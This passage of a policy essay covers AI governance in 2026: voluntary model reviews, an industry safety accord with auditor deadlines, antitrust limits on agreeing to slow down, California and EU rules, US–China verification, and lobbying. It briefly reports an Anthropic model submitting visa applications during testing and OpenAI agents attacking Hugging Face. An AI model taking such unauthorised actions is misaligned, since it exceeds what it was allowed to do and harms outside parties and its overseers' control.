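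Ten days before this order, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and ruled out compulsory licences. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the earlier order laid the groundwork for a workable system but should have made that system mandatory. According to an article in Just Security, an online law journal, courts would quickly block compulsory licences unless a statute supported them.

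Something close to a licence emerged anyway. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress describes how OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June at the government's request, and the government approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of American politics, reached the same view of the system in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In October, the administration still hadn't published the framework for these reviews, so the public didn't know which models it covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

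This kind of control works best on models that a company runs on its own computers. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, though export controls can still work at other points.

### Six signatures and no penalties

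In September, after leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, Trump invited several of them to the White House. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, work with an outside auditor and set up a board committee to read the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already doing some of this.

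Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, and earlier the same day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center replied that only liability, regulation and a change to the AI race itself would reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, however, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

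The original text had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December:

| Deadline | What each company must do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
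| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The dates make the accord more useful, because from January anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and each company hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development.

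A government task force oversees the accord. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. The task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Officials may learn what rules they need by responding to particular incidents. It is too early to tell whether the accord will succeed as a correction.

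### Is it illegal to agree to slow down?

Competition law normally protects customers by stopping rivals from making deals with each other, but in AI it may also stop companies from agreeing to be careful.

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division on 18 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies made an illegal deal when their leaders endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it came out. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money, but they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

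The plaintiffs will have to show that a few public messages amounted to an agreement, which looks difficult. But the companies have reason to worry about going further. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defense for an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, and left it to Congress to decide whether competition was dangerous. Agreeing to slow down also carries legal risk. In 1969, the Justice Department sued America's big carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled.

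Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" where he would agree to one, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration suspected the companies of trying to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

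Antitrust law may already allow AI companies to cooperate on safety. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. The lawyer Evan Miller agrees that companies have more room than the debate suggests, and his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes to coordination. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One answer it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. In February, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026).

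Companies can probably share safety research and test results now without breaking antitrust law. Slowing the race would take an agreement to delay training, which is legally much riskier. The safest solution is for a government to set the limit, because companies would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with each other.

### A law in force and a law postponed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

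A $1 million fine can't change the incentives in a race between AI companies, since Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every twelve minutes. The law works mainly by making companies' conduct visible. A company that breaks its own published promises also risks lawsuits and bad publicity.

The law may also be starting to miss some of the models it was meant to cover. It defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10^26 operations to train, and Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. A developer that has trained a model above that threshold still has to follow the general rules, but some of its most capable new models might not count as frontier models. State officials have to review the definitions every year, which gives them a chance to fix this.

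The European Union's AI Act goes much further on paper. It imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies were due to start complying with most of these duties in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that Europe was falling behind.

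The second reason is an example of race dynamics influencing a regulator. Still, the EU postponed the duties without repealing them, and the same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. Separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the delay affects frontier companies less than businesses that use AI to evaluate people.

### Washington and Beijing

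A national law can't bind a foreign rival. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump made clear that he didn't want much more, telling reporters, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

China's government hasn't embraced a slowdown either. A TechRadar feature, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, reports that Beijing dismissed the American companies' calls as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, which is unlikely to have made his proposal more appealing to Beijing. Broader summits have also become less ambitious. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, notes that the 2023 declaration at Bletchley Park in England focused heavily on safety, while the New Delhi Declaration of 2026 stresses "industry-led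 voluntary measures".

An incident channel is a modest start, but it could matter. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to ban most nuclear tests that August. They left out underground tests, partly because they couldn't agree on how to inspect them.

Verification would be the hardest part of an AI treaty as well. Suppose both countries limited training runs to 10^26 operations. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the countries would have to cut the limit to about 3 × 10^24 after two years to hold capabilities steady. A run at the original limit takes about 32,000 H100 chips three months, and satellites can spot a data centre of that size. A run at the later limit would take about 900 chips for the same period, and those could fit in an ordinary building. A treaty based on computing power might therefore work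 for a few years, but after that governments would need another way to check on each other.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of signing an agreement before arranging how to verify it. But neither government has seriously tested what the other would accept on AI, so it is too early to say that coordination has failed.

### Do unusual company structures help?

Anthropic and OpenAI both have structures meant to protect them from pressure for profit. The companies' actions are better evidence of whether these structures work than their reassuring charters are.

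Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the purpose, so the public can't enforce it. A company can also give up this status. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI had quietly done so in 2024.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose some of the company's directors. It picked technology executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Both know how to run fast-growing companies, but neither was known for AI safety work. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in 2026, its policy required the board to consult the trust, and the change went ahead. Nothing public shows that the trust has ever overruled the company's managers. The six-week training delay is evidence of restraint, but Amodei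 presented it as the company's decision, not the trust's.

OpenAI provides a much clearer test. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled it dismissed Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, but he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The case is an imperfect example of the third test because the board didn't say it was trying to slow AI down.

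Outsiders later had more success. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but dropped it in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the structure it then adopted, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors, and the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release. The Foundation also received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, so it has more to give to charity if OpenAI grows faster.

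OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company's safety chief explained the decision, and there is no public sign that the Foundation forced it. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. These structures have made restraint easier to justify, but they haven't yet visibly imposed it on managers who didn't want it.

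### Can money capture the regulators?

The incentives that drive the race also give companies a reason to influence anyone who might stop it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies care more about the rules than anyone else does because each has more money at stake. If a weak rule costs 330 million Americans $100 billion, each loses about $300, and few will campaign against the rule over that amount, while a handful of companies that gain the same $100 billion will pay for lobbyists.

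OpenAI increased its spending on federal lobbying from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $24 million on lobbying in 2024, across all subjects. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support election candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

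These amounts are tiny for the industry. If a law would cost AI companies $50 billion, spending $125 million to oppose it pays off if that lowers its chance of passing by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

But wealthy companies don't always get the policies they want. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although large technology companies had wanted the ban. In the 2026 midterms, voters in some places also voted against the AI buildout. The industry is also divided, with Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future funding opposing sides.

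California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, after OpenAI, Meta and others had opposed it, and signed the transparency law a year later. The companies' opposition probably weakened and delayed the rules, but it didn't prevent them. Lobbying tends to have this effect. The leaded petrol industry also delayed a rule for decades but didn't stop it. Regulators may have less time to act on AI than they had with leaded petrol.

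### Could regulation make things worse?

Other critics worry more about strong rules than weak ones. A writer for AEI, a free-market think tank, warns that a licensing system could become "a competitive moat that protects incumbents". A large company can hire fifty lawyers to fill in forms, but a start-up can't. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has similar doubts. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions.

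There is good evidence that rules can change incentives. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that Europe's privacy law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones.

Limiting a rule to companies that are already large answers the worry about small start-ups quite well. California's strictest duties cover developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a company that can pay $140 million or more for one training run can also afford an auditor. This reply is less convincing for a company in fourth place, since any limit on pace tends to preserve the existing ranking. AEI would instead let industry standards emerge from experience, which works for harms that companies can survive and learn from.

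The other worry is that the state could abuse its power over AI companies. The James Madison Institute argues that if companies can't earn money from a model until the White House approves it, an administration can demand concessions in return. It fears that the US government could come to resemble China's, which decides what AI products may output. The Center for American Progress, which usually disagrees with groups like the Institute, adds that under a secret system a president could give his own party early access to a new model before an election. It also notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it withdrew the company's models.

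These dangers argue more strongly against secret, informal power than against regulation. A statute could set a time limit on any order, require the government to publish its reasons and let the company appeal to a court. The Center for American Progress wants such safeguards, and Anthropic asked for much the same on the night it switched off its models. But Congress would have to pass the law, and Duball reports that it remains at an impasse while Trump opposes federal legislation. In the meantime, the government still has the power it used in June, and none of those limits apply.
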